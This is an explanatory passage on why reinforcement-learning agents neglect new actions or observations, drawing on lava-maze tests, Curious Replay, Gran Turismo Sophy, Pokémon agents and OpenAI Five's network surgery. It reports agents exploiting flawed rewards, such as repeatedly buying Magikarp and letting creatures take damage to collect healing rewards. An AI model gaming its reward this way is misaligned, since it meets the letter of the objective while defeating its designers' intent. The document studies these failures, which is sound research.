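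### Safe lava and a new ball

In one of these tests, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* trained agents to cross an eight-by-eight maze with lava along one side. Touching the lava ended the attempt with no reward, so the agents learned to take a longer route around it. The lava then became harmless, but the agents received no signal of the change. The reward for reaching the goal fell slightly with every step, and the scores imply that the change shortened the best route from about 18 steps to about 6.

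An agent trained with PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, took about 139,000 further steps to adapt to the new route. DreamerV2 never found it, even in runs that continued for 2.5 million steps. DreamerV2 learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on events that the model simulates. Its model still predicted that lava was deadly, and the old route still worked, so the agent collected no evidence against the prediction. The PPO agent kept varying its actions slightly at random, which eventually took it into the lava.

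DreamerV2 did adapt quickly when a door needed a different key, recovering in about 530,000 steps while PPO took 2.25 million. The old policy stopped working in that test, so the agent had to try something else. The lava test also gave the agents little incentive to change, since the shorter route raised the reward only from 0.972 to 0.991. Each result is an average of just three runs. An agent might respond sooner to a more valuable shortcut, but only after trying it at least once.

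Another experiment in the dissertation compared plain PPO with ten versions that encouraged the agent to explore more. Only some found the route through the safe lava. Adding random noise to the network's weights worked well in other tests but failed here. The best result came from DIAYN, a method that trains the agent to behave in many distinguishable ways. Its combined score for performance before and after the change was 0.970, but plain PPO scored 0.966. The score doesn't separate the methods well, because the long route already earned nearly the full reward.

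Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, tested how soon an agent would touch a new object. The agent explored an empty arena for 500,000 steps, and then a magenta ball appeared near the centre. The agent, a version of DreamerV2 called Plan2Explore, had no task but received a reward for visiting situations that its models could not yet predict reliably. It took ten times longer to interact with the ball than an agent that had the ball from the start, even though a ball that rolls when pushed should have been the most interesting thing in the arena. Animals, by contrast, investigate an object sooner if it appears in a place they already know.

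The agent ignored the ball because its model still represented it poorly after tens of thousands of steps of seeing it, not because of a bad experience. The agent stores its past experience in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. If the buffer keeps everything, 10,000 steps after the ball appears only about 2% of the samples come from the arena with the ball. The agent therefore learns too little about the ball for its model to predict what would happen if the agent pushed it.

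Kauvar and colleagues changed how often the agent trains on each experience. In their method, Curious Replay, experience $i$ has the priority

$$p_i = c\,\beta^{v_i} + \bigl(|\mathcal{L}_i| + \epsilon\bigr)^{\alpha}$$

where $v_i$ is the number of times the agent has already trained on the experience and $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the model's error on it. The other symbols are constants. With $\beta = 0.7$, the first term falls to about 17% of its original size after five uses, so new experiences take precedence. The second term favours whatever the model still predicts badly.

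With this change, the agent made its first five contacts with the ball within about 50,000 steps, more than six times faster than before. With only the first term, it took about 220,000 steps, and with only the second, it took about 180,000. Each version had seven runs.

Curious Replay also helped when an agent gained new abilities. Kauvar and colleagues restricted how three simulated bodies could move, trained agents to control them, and removed the restrictions after 500,000 steps. The agents could earn the maximum reward only by using the newly allowed movements. After another 250,000 steps, ordinary DreamerV2 had an average return of 121, compared with 508 for DreamerV2 with Curious Replay.

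In Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools, the effect was smaller but still clear. Curious Replay raised the score of a newer agent, DreamerV3, from 14.5% to 19.4%, while humans score about 50%. Each new tool in Crafter gives access to new materials, so the agent keeps meeting features that most of its stored experience doesn't cover. The agent with Curious Replay made an iron sword in two of ten runs, which DreamerV3 never did with its original replay.

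### Opportunities that seldom arise

An agent may also fail to learn a skill because it rarely gets a chance to practise it. Wurman and colleagues found this while developing Gran Turismo Sophy and call it the *exposure problem*. Their example is the slingshot pass, in which a driver follows closely behind an opponent on a long straight, gains speed from the reduced air resistance and then pulls out to overtake. The right conditions may occur a few times in a race or not at all, and they depend on where the opponent drives. If the opponent always keeps to the right during training, the agent learns to pass only on the left, and a human can block it by driving on the left.

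More random steering would hardly help, because the agent can't put another car in front of itself. The team instead used a method they call *mixed-scenario training*. A retired competitive driver identified a few situations on each track that were likely to decide a race, and the team started many training runs in varied versions of them. For slipstream passes, simple control programs kept the opponents on chosen paths, including ones on the left. Other scenarios for the Sarthe track covered a crowded start with eight cars and a difficult set of bends near the end of the lap.

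This gives the agent more useful trials without making its policy more random. In the shield example, if half of all training situations came just before a strong attack, casting at random would gain 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 on average. The agent would have no reason to abandon the spell while learning when to use it. But it would also need practice in ordinary situations, or it might learn to cast all the time. Sophy's training therefore included full laps with zero, one, two, three or seven opponents nearby.

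A *curriculum* usually starts with easy tasks and replaces them with harder ones. Sophy's training kept all the scenarios throughout, and Wurman and colleagues report that it didn't need such a sequence. They did have to control the mixture, because random samples from Sophy's replay buffer sometimes contained too few examples of a skill, which the agent then partly forgot. The team stored each kind of scenario in a separate table and took a fixed share of every training batch from each one.

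The researchers measured the effect in the same team races they used to test the passing term, where 19.5 points is a tie.

| Training | Average team score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 19.73 |
| Without opponents on controlled paths | 19.41 |
| Without slipstream scenarios | 18.57 |
| Without slipstream scenarios or separate tables | 16.73 |

The slipstream scenarios therefore added about 1.2 points. Removing the separate tables as well lowered the score by another 1.8, so giving the agent the right situations was only part of the solution. Controlling the opponents' paths made little difference here. It may matter more against people, who could notice that the agent passes on only one side. Even with the full method, the agent's success in a slipstream test rose and fell during training.

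OpenAI varied the items that heroes carried. A script bought a standard set for each hero, but in training it randomly added, removed or swapped some items, so the agent had to play with and against items it would otherwise have rarely seen. However, according to Berner and colleagues, a team with random items is likely to play worse than one with the carefully chosen set.

### Rewards for randomness and novelty

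Developers can also reward exploration directly. A common method is an *entropy bonus*, which pays the agent for keeping its choices unpredictable. Entropy is

$$S = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a)$$

and the training objective includes $c\,S$, where the constant $c$ sets the strength of the bonus. $S$ is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely.

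The shield example shows why $c$ is hard to choose. If the agent can't recognise a good moment to cast the shield, the policy that maximises average return plus the bonus casts it with odds of $e^{-0.375/c}$ to 1. With $c = 0.01$, the agent almost never casts it. Keeping the chance of casting near 1% requires a $c$ of about 0.08. But the bonus applies to every decision, so when the agent chooses between two familiar actions whose returns differ by 0.1, the same $c$ makes it pick the worse one more than a fifth of the time.

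OpenAI found a similar trade-off in its Dota 2 tests. Of the bonus strengths it tried early in training, 0.01 worked best. With weaker bonuses the agent explored too little, and with stronger ones it did much worse because its actions were too random. It could still learn without a bonus, but more slowly. These tests measured overall skill, so they don't show whether the bonus kept the agent from neglecting any particular feature.

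In *Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) tried four strengths of the bonus between 0.000001 and 0.001, found that it made no significant difference, and then left it out. Random button presses are a poor way to explore a game in which the player must walk long distances and complete tasks in order. If a task takes five particular actions in a row and the agent takes each with a probability of 10%, it will succeed on average once in 100,000 attempts.

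A *novelty reward* gives the agent a more definite reason to go somewhere new. In 2018, OpenAI trained agents to seek states in which they could not predict what would happen next. Willison (2018) noted in *31st October 2018* that this was the first method of its kind to exceed average human performance on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards. But unpredictable things are not always useful. Whidden's agent earned rewards when the screen changed noticeably, and at one stage it stood watching the animated water.

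Some methods avoid this trap by rewarding only changes that result from the agent's own actions. In the lava tests, however, the method of this kind did not find the shortcut consistently, which suggests that an agent trained this way may ignore a change it did not cause, such as lava that has become safe.

The simplest novelty reward in Pleines and colleagues' experiments gives the agent 0.005 for each new square it visits in an attempt. Without it, the agent barely left its home town and reached none of the milestones the researchers had set. Each version had five runs, so this is good evidence that the agent needed help to explore. The size of the reward also mattered. Completing an event, such as winning an important battle, gives 2, the same as visiting 400 new squares. When the researchers multiplied the novelty reward by ten, 40 new squares gave as much reward as an event, and the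 agent rarely beat Brock.

The effect also depended on how long an attempt lasted. In the main version, the agent started with 10,240 steps and received 2,048 more for each event. When every attempt lasted a fixed 81,920 steps, an agent with the larger novelty reward got as far as the second major opponent's city. But it avoided battles and menus, which are a large part of the game, because they used up steps it could spend visiting new squares.

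OpenAI also used a penalty to try to break its agent's habit of moving its five heroes around as a group, which brought quick rewards from fights. Under the lane assignments described earlier, the penalty for leaving a lane was strong, equivalent to losing 25 gold per second at the start of a game, but the later comparison found little benefit early in training. The agent may have dropped the habit anyway, or one of the team's many other changes may have ended it. The Roshan change came from the same list of remedies and has never had a comparable test.

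### Paying the agent to use the feature

If an agent ignores a feature, the most direct response is to add a reward for using it. The agent may then use the feature whenever doing so earns the reward, even when it serves no purpose in the game.

Whidden's agent at first ran away from every battle, because its reward depended only on seeing new things. He added the reward for the total level of its creatures so that it would fight and catch more creatures. It did, but it also found a salesman who sells Magikarp, a weak creature. Each purchase added five levels to the total, and the agent bought Magikarp more than 10,000 times during training.

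Pleines and colleagues also based part of their reward on levels, but reduced that part to a quarter once the levels totalled more than 22, about what a player needs for the second major opponent. This gave the agent less reason to keep raising levels for their own sake. Their reward for healing worked less well, because restoring one creature from no health to full health gave 2.5, more than the 2 for winning an important battle, and the agent lost nothing when its creatures were hurt. It could earn more by letting them take damage and healing them again. Agents that started with the creature Bulbasaur exploited this, and reached the first milestone in 94% of attempts and the second in none.

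The bicycle reward had the same flaw, while OpenAI Five's reward for health avoided it by penalizing lost health. But a reward of that kind may not be enough to teach an unskilled agent to use the feature. Rewarding only the first few uses would limit pointless repetition, but an agent that still can't use the feature well when those rewards stop has the same reason as before to abandon it.

### Demonstrations and scripts

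People who know how to use a feature can show the agent when it is useful. If a skilled player in the shield example casts only at the right moments, 100,000 recorded decisions contain about 5,000 well-timed casts. Over the same number of decisions, an agent that casts once in a thousand would make five well-timed casts and 95 badly timed ones.

*Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (Grigsby, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used recorded games in this way. Public logs of Pokémon battles show only what a spectator would see, so the researchers first reconstructed what each player had known at the time. The agent could then learn from human decisions instead of discovering every tactic by trial and error. AlphaStar, which learned to play StarCraft II, used statistics from human games to guide what it built and in what order. OpenAI Five learned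 almost entirely without human data and relied on scripts for comparable decisions, such as which items to buy.

Comparing these projects doesn't show how much the demonstrations contributed, because the games and algorithms also differed. Demonstrations are also limited when a game adds an action, because nobody has yet recorded good examples of it, and early players may use it badly.

A team that later completed Pokémon Red with reinforcement learning used scripts for some of the features that were hardest to discover. *The Environment*, the developers' account of the project, explains that a few parts of the game depend on human knowledge that the agent can't easily get from playing. A person who reads that an item teaches a move called Surf can guess that it lets a creature cross water, but an agent sees a menu entry that does nothing useful in most places. The agent must teach the move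 to a suitable creature, go to the water's edge and select the move there before it is useful.

The developers scripted the use of Surf and several similar abilities. They also scripted Cut, which removes small trees that block the way, but later let the agent control it. They think further tests and better-tuned rewards could probably make the scripts for Surf and some other features unnecessary. According to their *Results* page, the agent has won the game with each script removed individually, but they have not yet had a stable enough run to show that it can win with all of them removed at once.

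## Why the learning signal for a new feature can be drowned out

An agent can keep taking a new action but still use it badly. This may happen when the same parameters also control a much more common behaviour, because that behaviour then produces nearly all the updates to those parameters.

Suppose a game character can walk and can plant lamps, and a single parameter $\theta$ sets how many squares ahead of the character both actions aim. Walking works best at 4 squares ahead, and lamps work best 4 squares behind, at −4. Of every 100 training samples, 99 involve walking and one involves a lamp. If the loss on each sample is the squared distance from the right value, the average loss is

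$$L(\theta) = 0.99\,(\theta-4)^2 + 0.01\,(\theta+4)^2$$

This is lowest at the weighted average of the two targets, 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 4 = 3.92. Walking then misses its target by 0.08 squares and lamps miss theirs by 7.92, so the character plants lamps almost exactly where it is heading. Further training doesn't help, because each lamp sample moves $\theta$ slightly towards −4 and the next 99 walking samples move it back.

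Counting every lamp sample 99 times would move the best value to 0, which is off by 4 squares for both actions. Giving each action its own parameter allows both values to be exact, but the lamp parameter would still change slowly. If each sample closes 1% of the remaining gap, the error for walking halves after about 70 samples, but the error for lamps takes about 6,900 to halve because only one sample in a hundred involves a lamp.

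A real network, however, can learn both answers with shared weights if its inputs distinguish the two situations and it has enough capacity. Sharing therefore doesn't always do lasting harm, and it can help when two behaviours need similar skills.

### Wards and teleports in OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, players place items called observer wards to reveal the surrounding area. OpenAI (2018) reported that its agent, which had beaten a team of very strong players the day before, often placed wards in what seemed to be the direction it was travelling. The network used one output to decide both where to move and where to place a ward, and the team hypothesised that most of this output's capacity went to movement. They split the output into two copies with the same initial parameters, so the agent's behaviour did not change at first but each copy could learn separately. With the same change, the new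 lamp parameter in the lamp example would start at 3.92 and reach about 0 after 6,900 samples.

OpenAI did not report whether ward placement improved after the split, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. The reward may also have contributed, because none of its 21 terms directly rewards placing a ward. The agent had to learn which positions were good from the rewards that the extra vision later made possible. That signal would be faint even if the output were used only for placing wards. Some of the placements may also have been sensible, since a ward ahead of a hero shows what the hero is about to meet.

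Teleporting raised a similar concern. The agent chose the target of a spell from up to 189 units, and Berner and colleagues found that with a single output for this choice, it learned to target combat spells very well. Teleporting moves a hero across the map for strategic reasons and is much rarer. They reasoned that its learning signal "would be drowned out" in a shared output, so they gave teleporting a separate one. This is a reason for a design choice, not a measurement of how badly the agent would have teleported with a shared output.

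The final design had two outputs for choosing units and three for choosing positions on a nine-by-nine grid, including one position output only for wards. The chosen action determined which outputs the game used, and training ignored the others. But all the outputs used the same recurrent layer, which held 84% of the network's parameters, so common behaviours could still dominate what that layer learned.

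The size of the updates matters as well as their frequency. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained language models with reinforcement learning on several tasks, which they sampled equally often. The squared size of the gradient for programming was up to 15 times that for mathematics. In a separate test with three kinds of mathematics, the squared gradient for simple arithmetic was up to 33 times that for the others, even though arithmetic improved least in the second half of training. Sampling the tasks with larger gradients more often brought no consistent benefit. An engineer who gives a new feature an equal share of the training samples therefore can't assume it will influence the network equally.

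### How one skill can hold back another

Two tasks *interfere* when an update that improves one makes the other worse. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) showed how interference can stall reinforcement learning even when both tasks are equally common.

Their smallest example has two situations and two actions, and the agent earns 1 for choosing the action that matches the situation. Each situation has its own parameter, but a third parameter makes one action more likely in both. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the probabilities of choosing correctly in the two situations, and let $u_k = J_k(1-J_k)$. Under policy-gradient training, the second skill improves at the rate

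$$\frac{dJ_2}{dt} = 2u_2^2 - u_1u_2$$

The first term comes from practising the second skill, and the other is the harm done by learning the first skill. If $J_1 = 0.5$ and $J_2 = 0.1$, the first skill improves at a rate of about 0.10, while the second gets worse at a rate of about 0.006. Once the agent has mastered the first skill, $u_1$ is close to zero and the harm stops, but by then the second skill may be very weak. At $J_2 = 0.01$ it improves at a rate of only 0.0002, compared with 0.125 at $J_2 = 0.5$. The total return therefore barely rises for a long time, creating a plateau in the learning curve.

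Giving the situations entirely separate parameters removes the interference. Supervised learning, which shows the network the correct action, also removes the plateau, even though the gradients conflict just as much. A supervised learner gets a strong correction when it is wrong, but a reinforcement learner has to find the right action before a reward can reinforce it. Interference and the early avoidance described in the previous section can therefore make each other worse.

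In tests with eight situations, the agent usually learned a few together and the rest one at a time, with each plateau longer than the last. Schaul and colleagues suggest that learning a new skill disturbs the old ones, and that updates for the old skills then undo most of the change. This would be a particular problem for a feature that arrives late in training. But they stress that many complex agents don't show these plateaus, perhaps because common training methods already reduce interference.

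In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in language models. They trained a model on 256 problems that it almost never solved, either alone or together with 256 easier ones. The easier problems sped up early progress on the hard ones, but the model then levelled off below what it reached when trained on the hard problems alone. In a test with two problems, an unrelated easy problem stalled progress on the hard one, while a related easy problem did less harm. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference. To counter it, they gave the model the opening of a human solution to some of the hard problems, which let it earn rewards on them.

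*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) offers some counter-evidence. It compares the gradients of different tasks and finds much less interference in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to copy example answers. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because even mild interference in reinforcement learning can make the agent succeed less often and so learn less from its next attempts.

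### Competition for limited capacity

A larger network has more room for rare behaviour. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied this in supervised learning, with networks that had to learn many tasks at once. Each task contains several patterns, and a network with room for $N$ patterns does best by keeping the $N$ with the highest *utility*. A pattern's utility is how often its task occurs multiplied by how much the pattern reduces the error on that task.

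Suppose a common task makes up 99% of the data, and its patterns reduce the error by 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. A rare task makes up the other 1%, and its most important pattern reduces the error by 1, so its utility, weighted by the task's share of the data, is 0.01. The common task's ninth pattern has a utility of 0.99/81, or about 0.012, and its tenth has 0.0099. The best network therefore keeps nine patterns from the common task, some of them nearly trivial, before it keeps any from the rare one.

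In experiments, small networks learned something each time they trained on a batch from the rare task but lost it before the next one. Larger networks retained more and built on it. Huang and colleagues found the same tendency in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, where only the larger ones learned tasks that were both rare and complex.

*Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence for reinforcement learning. Its agent chooses between two branches, S and E, and must then reproduce two of three numbers. In the simplest version, the network has only two dimensions to store the three numbers. On branch S, the first and second numbers never appear together, so the best network for S stores them in the same dimension. On branch E, they sometimes appear together, and this network then mixes them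 up.

In one worked example, a network fitted to S earns 0 on S and −0.5 on E, so the agent mostly chooses S. Because the agent mostly chooses S, its network continues to handle E badly, even though a network of the same size fitted to E would earn 0.5 there.

Shi and colleagues then trained agents with PPO, making sure the agents kept experiencing both branches. All 100 agents that began with a high chance of choosing E ended up choosing it more than half the time, but only four of the 100 that began with a low chance did. When the researchers widened the network's bottleneck from 2 dimensions to 64, without changing the number of parameters, every agent came to favour E. This is good evidence that limited capacity caused the trap, although the researchers had designed the task to produce one.

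They also tried a remedy in Crafter, the survival game from the previous section. They grouped the agent's experience by the best pickaxe or sword it held, and divided a quarter of the training weight equally among the groups. The average score rose from 7.83 to 8.43, with gains in all three pairs of runs. They acknowledge that such gains don't show that competition for capacity was the original problem.

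### Easy cues that hide useful ones

A network may also ignore an observation because an easier cue already gives the right answer. Most research on this concerns supervised classification. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for cases where frequent cues slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) extended the idea to any strong cue that prevents a network from learning others.

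In standard classifier training, the gradient from an example is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the correct label. With two labels, $p$ starts at about 0.5. Once an easy cue has raised it to 0.99, the signal for learning any other cue from that example is 50 times weaker. Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrated this with points on a plane. When they shifted the points slightly so that horizontal position alone separated the two classes, the network ignored vertical position. Longer training didn't change this, but a penalty on very confident outputs did.

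*Simplicity bias* is a network's tendency to rely on the simplest cue available. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah and colleagues (2020) joined pairs of images so that a handwritten 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck. Either image was enough to identify the class, but the networks used only the digit. When they randomised the digits, performance fell to chance, while randomising the vehicles made no difference. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reproduced this kind of result with a standard network, but found that changing the function each artificial neuron computes could steer the network towards either image.

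These results don't directly apply to an agent that ignores a new observation. The vehicle was redundant during training, so the network could ignore it without performing worse. A redundant observation is not strictly an unused feature, though it may become one if the easier cue later stops working.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar problem in reinforcement learning. A simulated mouse earns a reward for finding cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. If returns range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in only 1% of mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average return can therefore produce a mouse that ignores the cheese. In the experiments, training on a fixed mixture of mazes produced such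 agents. Methods that selected mazes where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible return did better, though not always. These results support the general concern, but they don't confirm gradient starvation, because the cause was the rarity of informative mazes.

The term "gradient starvation" also has another meaning in reinforcement learning. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) uses it for a failure of a training method that compares the reward for each of a language model's attempts at a problem with the average for its group. If all the attempts in a group fail or all succeed, their rewards are identical and the gradient is zero. This happened in 69% of the recorded groups in one run with four attempts per group. Unlike the other kind of gradient starvation, this one doesn't involve an easy cue.

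### Testing whether an agent uses a feature

Counting how often an agent uses a feature is easy but can mislead. Take the shield spell from the previous section, which adds 2 to the return when a strong attack is coming and subtracts 0.5 otherwise. In 10,000 decisions with 500 good moments to cast it, four agents might use the spell as follows.

| Agent | Casts | Good moments used | Total effect on return |
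|---|---|---|---|
| Casts at every good moment and no other | 500 | 100% | +1,000 |
| Casts at random | 500 | 5% | −187.5 |
| Casts rarely but always at a good moment | 50 | 10% | +100 |
| Never casts | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The agent that casts 50 times does better than the one that casts 500 times at random. If there had been only 50 good moments, 50 casts would have been the right number. An unused action may also be useful as a threat, if opponents hold back because they know the agent could take it. A low count is therefore a reason to investigate, and a useful measure has to include the moments when the action would have helped.

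In a simulator, developers can find those moments by saving the game just before the agent could use the feature. They force the action in one copy and forbid it in another, then let the agent continue in both, repeating the comparison to average out chance. If forcing the action raises the return, the agent missed an opportunity. If it doesn't, the agent may lack the skill to follow up, so developers can also check with a demonstration by a person or a script.

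For an observation, the equivalent test is to mask it and see whether the agent's choices or results change. A drop in performance may only mean that the network performs badly on unfamiliar replacement values. For example, random changes to the 128 leftover numbers in OpenAI Five's network made the agent worse, although the numbers carried no information. Shuffling real values between games reduces this risk, but it can still create impossible combinations.

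If masking an observation changes nothing, the agent may be neglecting it, or it may not matter. *A Relative Ignorability Framework for Decision-Relevant Observability* (2025) illustrates this with a small grid that has a hidden setting. An agent that couldn't see the setting still achieved a nearly perfect return when the setting didn't affect the best action, but learned the wrong policy when it did. Comparing an agent that has the observation with one trained without it can help show whether the observation is useful, as long as the first agent learns to use it.

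Developers can test whether an action contributes to winning by playing the normal agent against an identical copy that can't take the action. OpenAI made a related comparison when it retrained its agent from scratch. The agent's skill fell as it began to use the Divine Rapier, but kept rising in a run where OpenAI had banned the item.

Small effects take many games to detect. If an action raises the win rate against the restricted copy from 50% to 51%, the difference exceeds two standard errors only after about 10,000 games, whereas a rise to 55% takes about 400. Starting games in situations where the action matters makes its effect easier to detect, but measuring how much it matters overall still requires ordinary games.

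If these tests show that the agent is missing an opportunity, its behaviour gives a clue to the cause. An agent that never places wards may have abandoned them too early, while one that places many in bad positions may be affected by interference. Schaul and colleagues recommend changing the network's size or structure, or training separate networks on the same fixed data, to see whether the problem disappears. For OpenAI Five's wards, a direct test would have been to train two copies of the agent for the same length of time, one with the shared output and one with the split output, and compare where each placed wards and how often it won.

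## Starting again or continuing from a trained agent

To split the output that placed OpenAI Five's wards, developers had to alter a network that had already trained for weeks. Developers who alter an agent's network or its environment can continue training the old agent or start again from random weights. Continuing keeps the agent's skills, but also any habit of ignoring a feature. Starting again discards both and requires another full training run.

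OpenAI changed its agent or the game about once every two weeks, while training an agent to a high level of skill took months. Berner and colleagues describe training from scratch as the safe and common response to such changes, but they could not do it that often. Instead they performed more than twenty successful surgeries on the trained network, along with many that failed. The agent had to switch to one new version of Dota 2 eight days before its match against the world champions, which left no time to train from scratch.

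### Editing a network without changing how it plays

Surgery aims to produce a new network that plays exactly as the old one did. For every state of the game $s$, the requirement is

$$\hat\pi\bigl(\hat E(s)\bigr)=\pi\bigl(E(s)\bigr)$$

Here $E$ turns the state into the list of numbers that the network receives, $\pi$ turns that list into action probabilities, and the hats mark the versions after surgery. The new list may be longer, but the action probabilities must stay the same.

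Suppose one unit in the network multiplies an observation of 2 by a weight of 0.5 and passes on 1. The developers then add another observation, with a value of 3. If its weight starts at a random value such as 0.8, the unit passes on 0.5 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4, which the later layers were not trained to handle. Berner and colleagues warn that such noise makes the agent play badly and causes large gradients that destroy learned behaviour. If the new weight starts at 0 instead, the unit still passes on 1.

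A weight of zero can still learn. If $L$ is the loss that training reduces, $y$ the unit's output, $x$ the new observation and $w$ its weight, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,x$$

and $w$ itself does not appear on the right. Suppose a slightly higher output would reduce the loss, with $\partial L/\partial y=-0.4$. The gradient is then −0.4 × 3 = −1.2. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight moves from 0 to 0.012, and the same observation now adds 0.036 to the output. If the observation is useless, the pushes from different situations tend to cancel and the weight stays near zero. Every observation added in this way therefore starts out ignored, and the agent begins to use it only if the gradients consistently favour doing so.

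To widen a layer, the team gave each new unit random incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to zero. If the existing units pass a total of 0.2 to the next layer and the new unit has a value of 0.7, the total is still 0.2 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.2. Training can then change the outgoing weight, just as it changes the weight on a new observation. If the incoming weights were also zero, the unit's value would be zero, so its outgoing weight would have no gradient, and in a simple layer neither set of weights would ever change. If the new units all had the same incoming weights, they would receive identical updates and keep computing the same thing.

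The agent's recurrent layer carries memory from one decision to the next by feeding its outputs back into itself, so the team could not separate the layer's incoming weights from its outgoing ones. In August 2018 they doubled this layer from 2,048 to 4,096 units, increasing the network from 44 million to 157 million parameters. They gave the new weights small random values, at the largest scale that did not noticeably lower the agent's TrueSkill.

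Inserting an observation can also shift others along the list, so each old weight has to be matched to its new position. Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019), in *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*, automated this matching, which had relied on manual work and rules of thumb. Their program labels every observation, follows the labels through the network's additions and multiplications, and records which weights each observation interacts with. Comparing the records for the old and new networks shows which weights to copy, move or create. When they added a group of 12 observations per hero to the version that had played OG, the program took about 38 seconds and could transfer 98.68% of the old parameters.

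Training could not resume at full speed, even after a perfect copy. The optimiser, Adam, scales each weight's updates using running averages of that weight's past gradients, and a new weight has no past gradients. OpenAI therefore set the learning rate to zero for the first several hours, so that the agent could play and build up these averages without changing any weights. The pause also gave the training games, which could each take up to two hours, time to reach their usual mixture of early and late play.

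The older versions used as opponents in a fifth of the games needed the same surgery. They were not trained again, so any damage would have been permanent.

Removing parts was harder than adding them. If an observation has a weight of 0.4 and its value ranges from −2 to 2, deleting it changes the unit's output by up to 0.8, so the network generally can't behave as before. The team left most obsolete observations in place and fixed them at constant values. One observation ended up in the network twice because the developers first entered it as a number to save work, then couldn't remove that version when they later added it properly as a category.

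### Handing over Buyback gradually

No edit to the network can guarantee the same level of play when the agent gains a new action or the game's rules change. After upgrades to Dota 2, however, the old policy usually played well enough to adapt smoothly.

Buyback, the option of reviving a dead hero for gold, caused more trouble when the team introduced it all at once. The agent was playing mostly against itself, so both allies and enemies misused the new action. The agent adapted its overall strategy to these games, and its skill dropped significantly. For example, a reckless attack might succeed against opponents who have wasted the gold they need to revive their defenders, but fail against opponents who have saved it. Berner and colleagues think the agent would probably have recovered, though perhaps only after repeating a large amount of training.

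The team avoided this by *annealing in* the new action. At first the agent controlled buyback in none of the training games, and the team slowly raised the share to 100%. When the share was 5%, the old strategy still worked in 19 games out of 20, so the agent had little reason to change it to compensate for its own mistakes with buyback. If TrueSkill fell, the team went back and raised the share more slowly. A fall in TrueSkill could signal a problem even when a change made the game harder, because the opponents faced the same change.

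Annealing gives the agent less practice than full control would, only a twentieth as much at a share of 5%. It also did not always stop the agent from abandoning a new action.

### A second agent trained from scratch

After the victory over OG, OpenAI trained another agent, Rerun, to find out what surgery had saved. Rerun started from random weights and used only the final versions of the game, network and training code.

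| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Training period | 10 months | About 2 months |
| Computation for training updates, in petaflop/s-days | 770 ± 50 | 150 ± 5 |
| Changes to the environment or network | More than 20 surgeries | None |
| Team spirit, start to end | 0.3 to 1 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Longest time horizon | 840 seconds | 360 seconds |
| Games won against the other | Under 2% | Over 98% |

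A petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a computer that performs a million billion operations per second. The figure for OpenAI Five covers training up to the match against OG. Both figures include only the computing used to calculate updates, which made up roughly 30% of OpenAI's computing costs. Most of the rest was spent on playing the training games.

Berner and colleagues give two end dates for Rerun, 12 June and 12 July 2019. The July date must be correct, because the run began on 18 May and lasted two months, and its schedule includes a change of learning rate on day 42, which was after 12 June.

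If the team had restarted training after each of twenty major surgeries, and each restart had taken two months, the project would have taken 40 months instead of 10. Berner and colleagues call this comparison naive and say they would probably have made fewer changes. After an early restart, the agent would also have had less skill to regain, and Rerun reached a TrueSkill of 210 in only 13 days. But Rerun used settings the team had worked out during the first ten months, and without them each restart might have taken longer.

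By the same rough estimate, twenty restarts that each used as much computation as Rerun would have taken about 3,000 petaflop/s-days, nearly four times as much as OpenAI Five. Five restarts would have taken 750, about as much as surgery did.

Rerun's 98% win rate shows that the same network could play much better than the continued agent did. Berner and colleagues expected Rerun to improve further, but stopped it because they only wanted to confirm that the final code could reproduce OpenAI Five's skill. The result doesn't isolate the harm done by surgery, because there was only one run of each kind and OpenAI Five had also been through older versions of the game, trials of settings that the team later reversed, and the frantic changes before The International.

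Training from scratch would have been useless for developing some of Rerun's features. For instance, the team expected the Bottle, an item, to matter only at high skill, and a weak agent gives no useful evidence about whether such a feature works. Rerun took 20 days to reach a TrueSkill of 232. If a feature matters only above that level, every test from scratch needs about that much training before it produces useful results. With surgery, the team could add the feature to its best agent and start testing it almost at once.

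Continuing from a trained agent also had limits. In *OpenAI Five defeats Dota 2 world champions*, OpenAI (2019) reported several weeks of training with up to 25 heroes. The agent's play with the new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of human players and was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the match, so the team left those heroes out. OpenAI suggested that the network might be too small, or that the new heroes might need better-matched opponents or more training time. In small runs from scratch, even 80 heroes slowed early training by only about 20%. Heroes may therefore be easier to learn together than to add after an agent has mastered the others, but those runs ended far below professional level, so they can't confirm this.

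### The Divine Rapier and the order of training

An agent that starts from scratch in the final environment encounters every feature while it is still unskilled. In Rerun, this appears to have caused a problem that did not occur in the original run.

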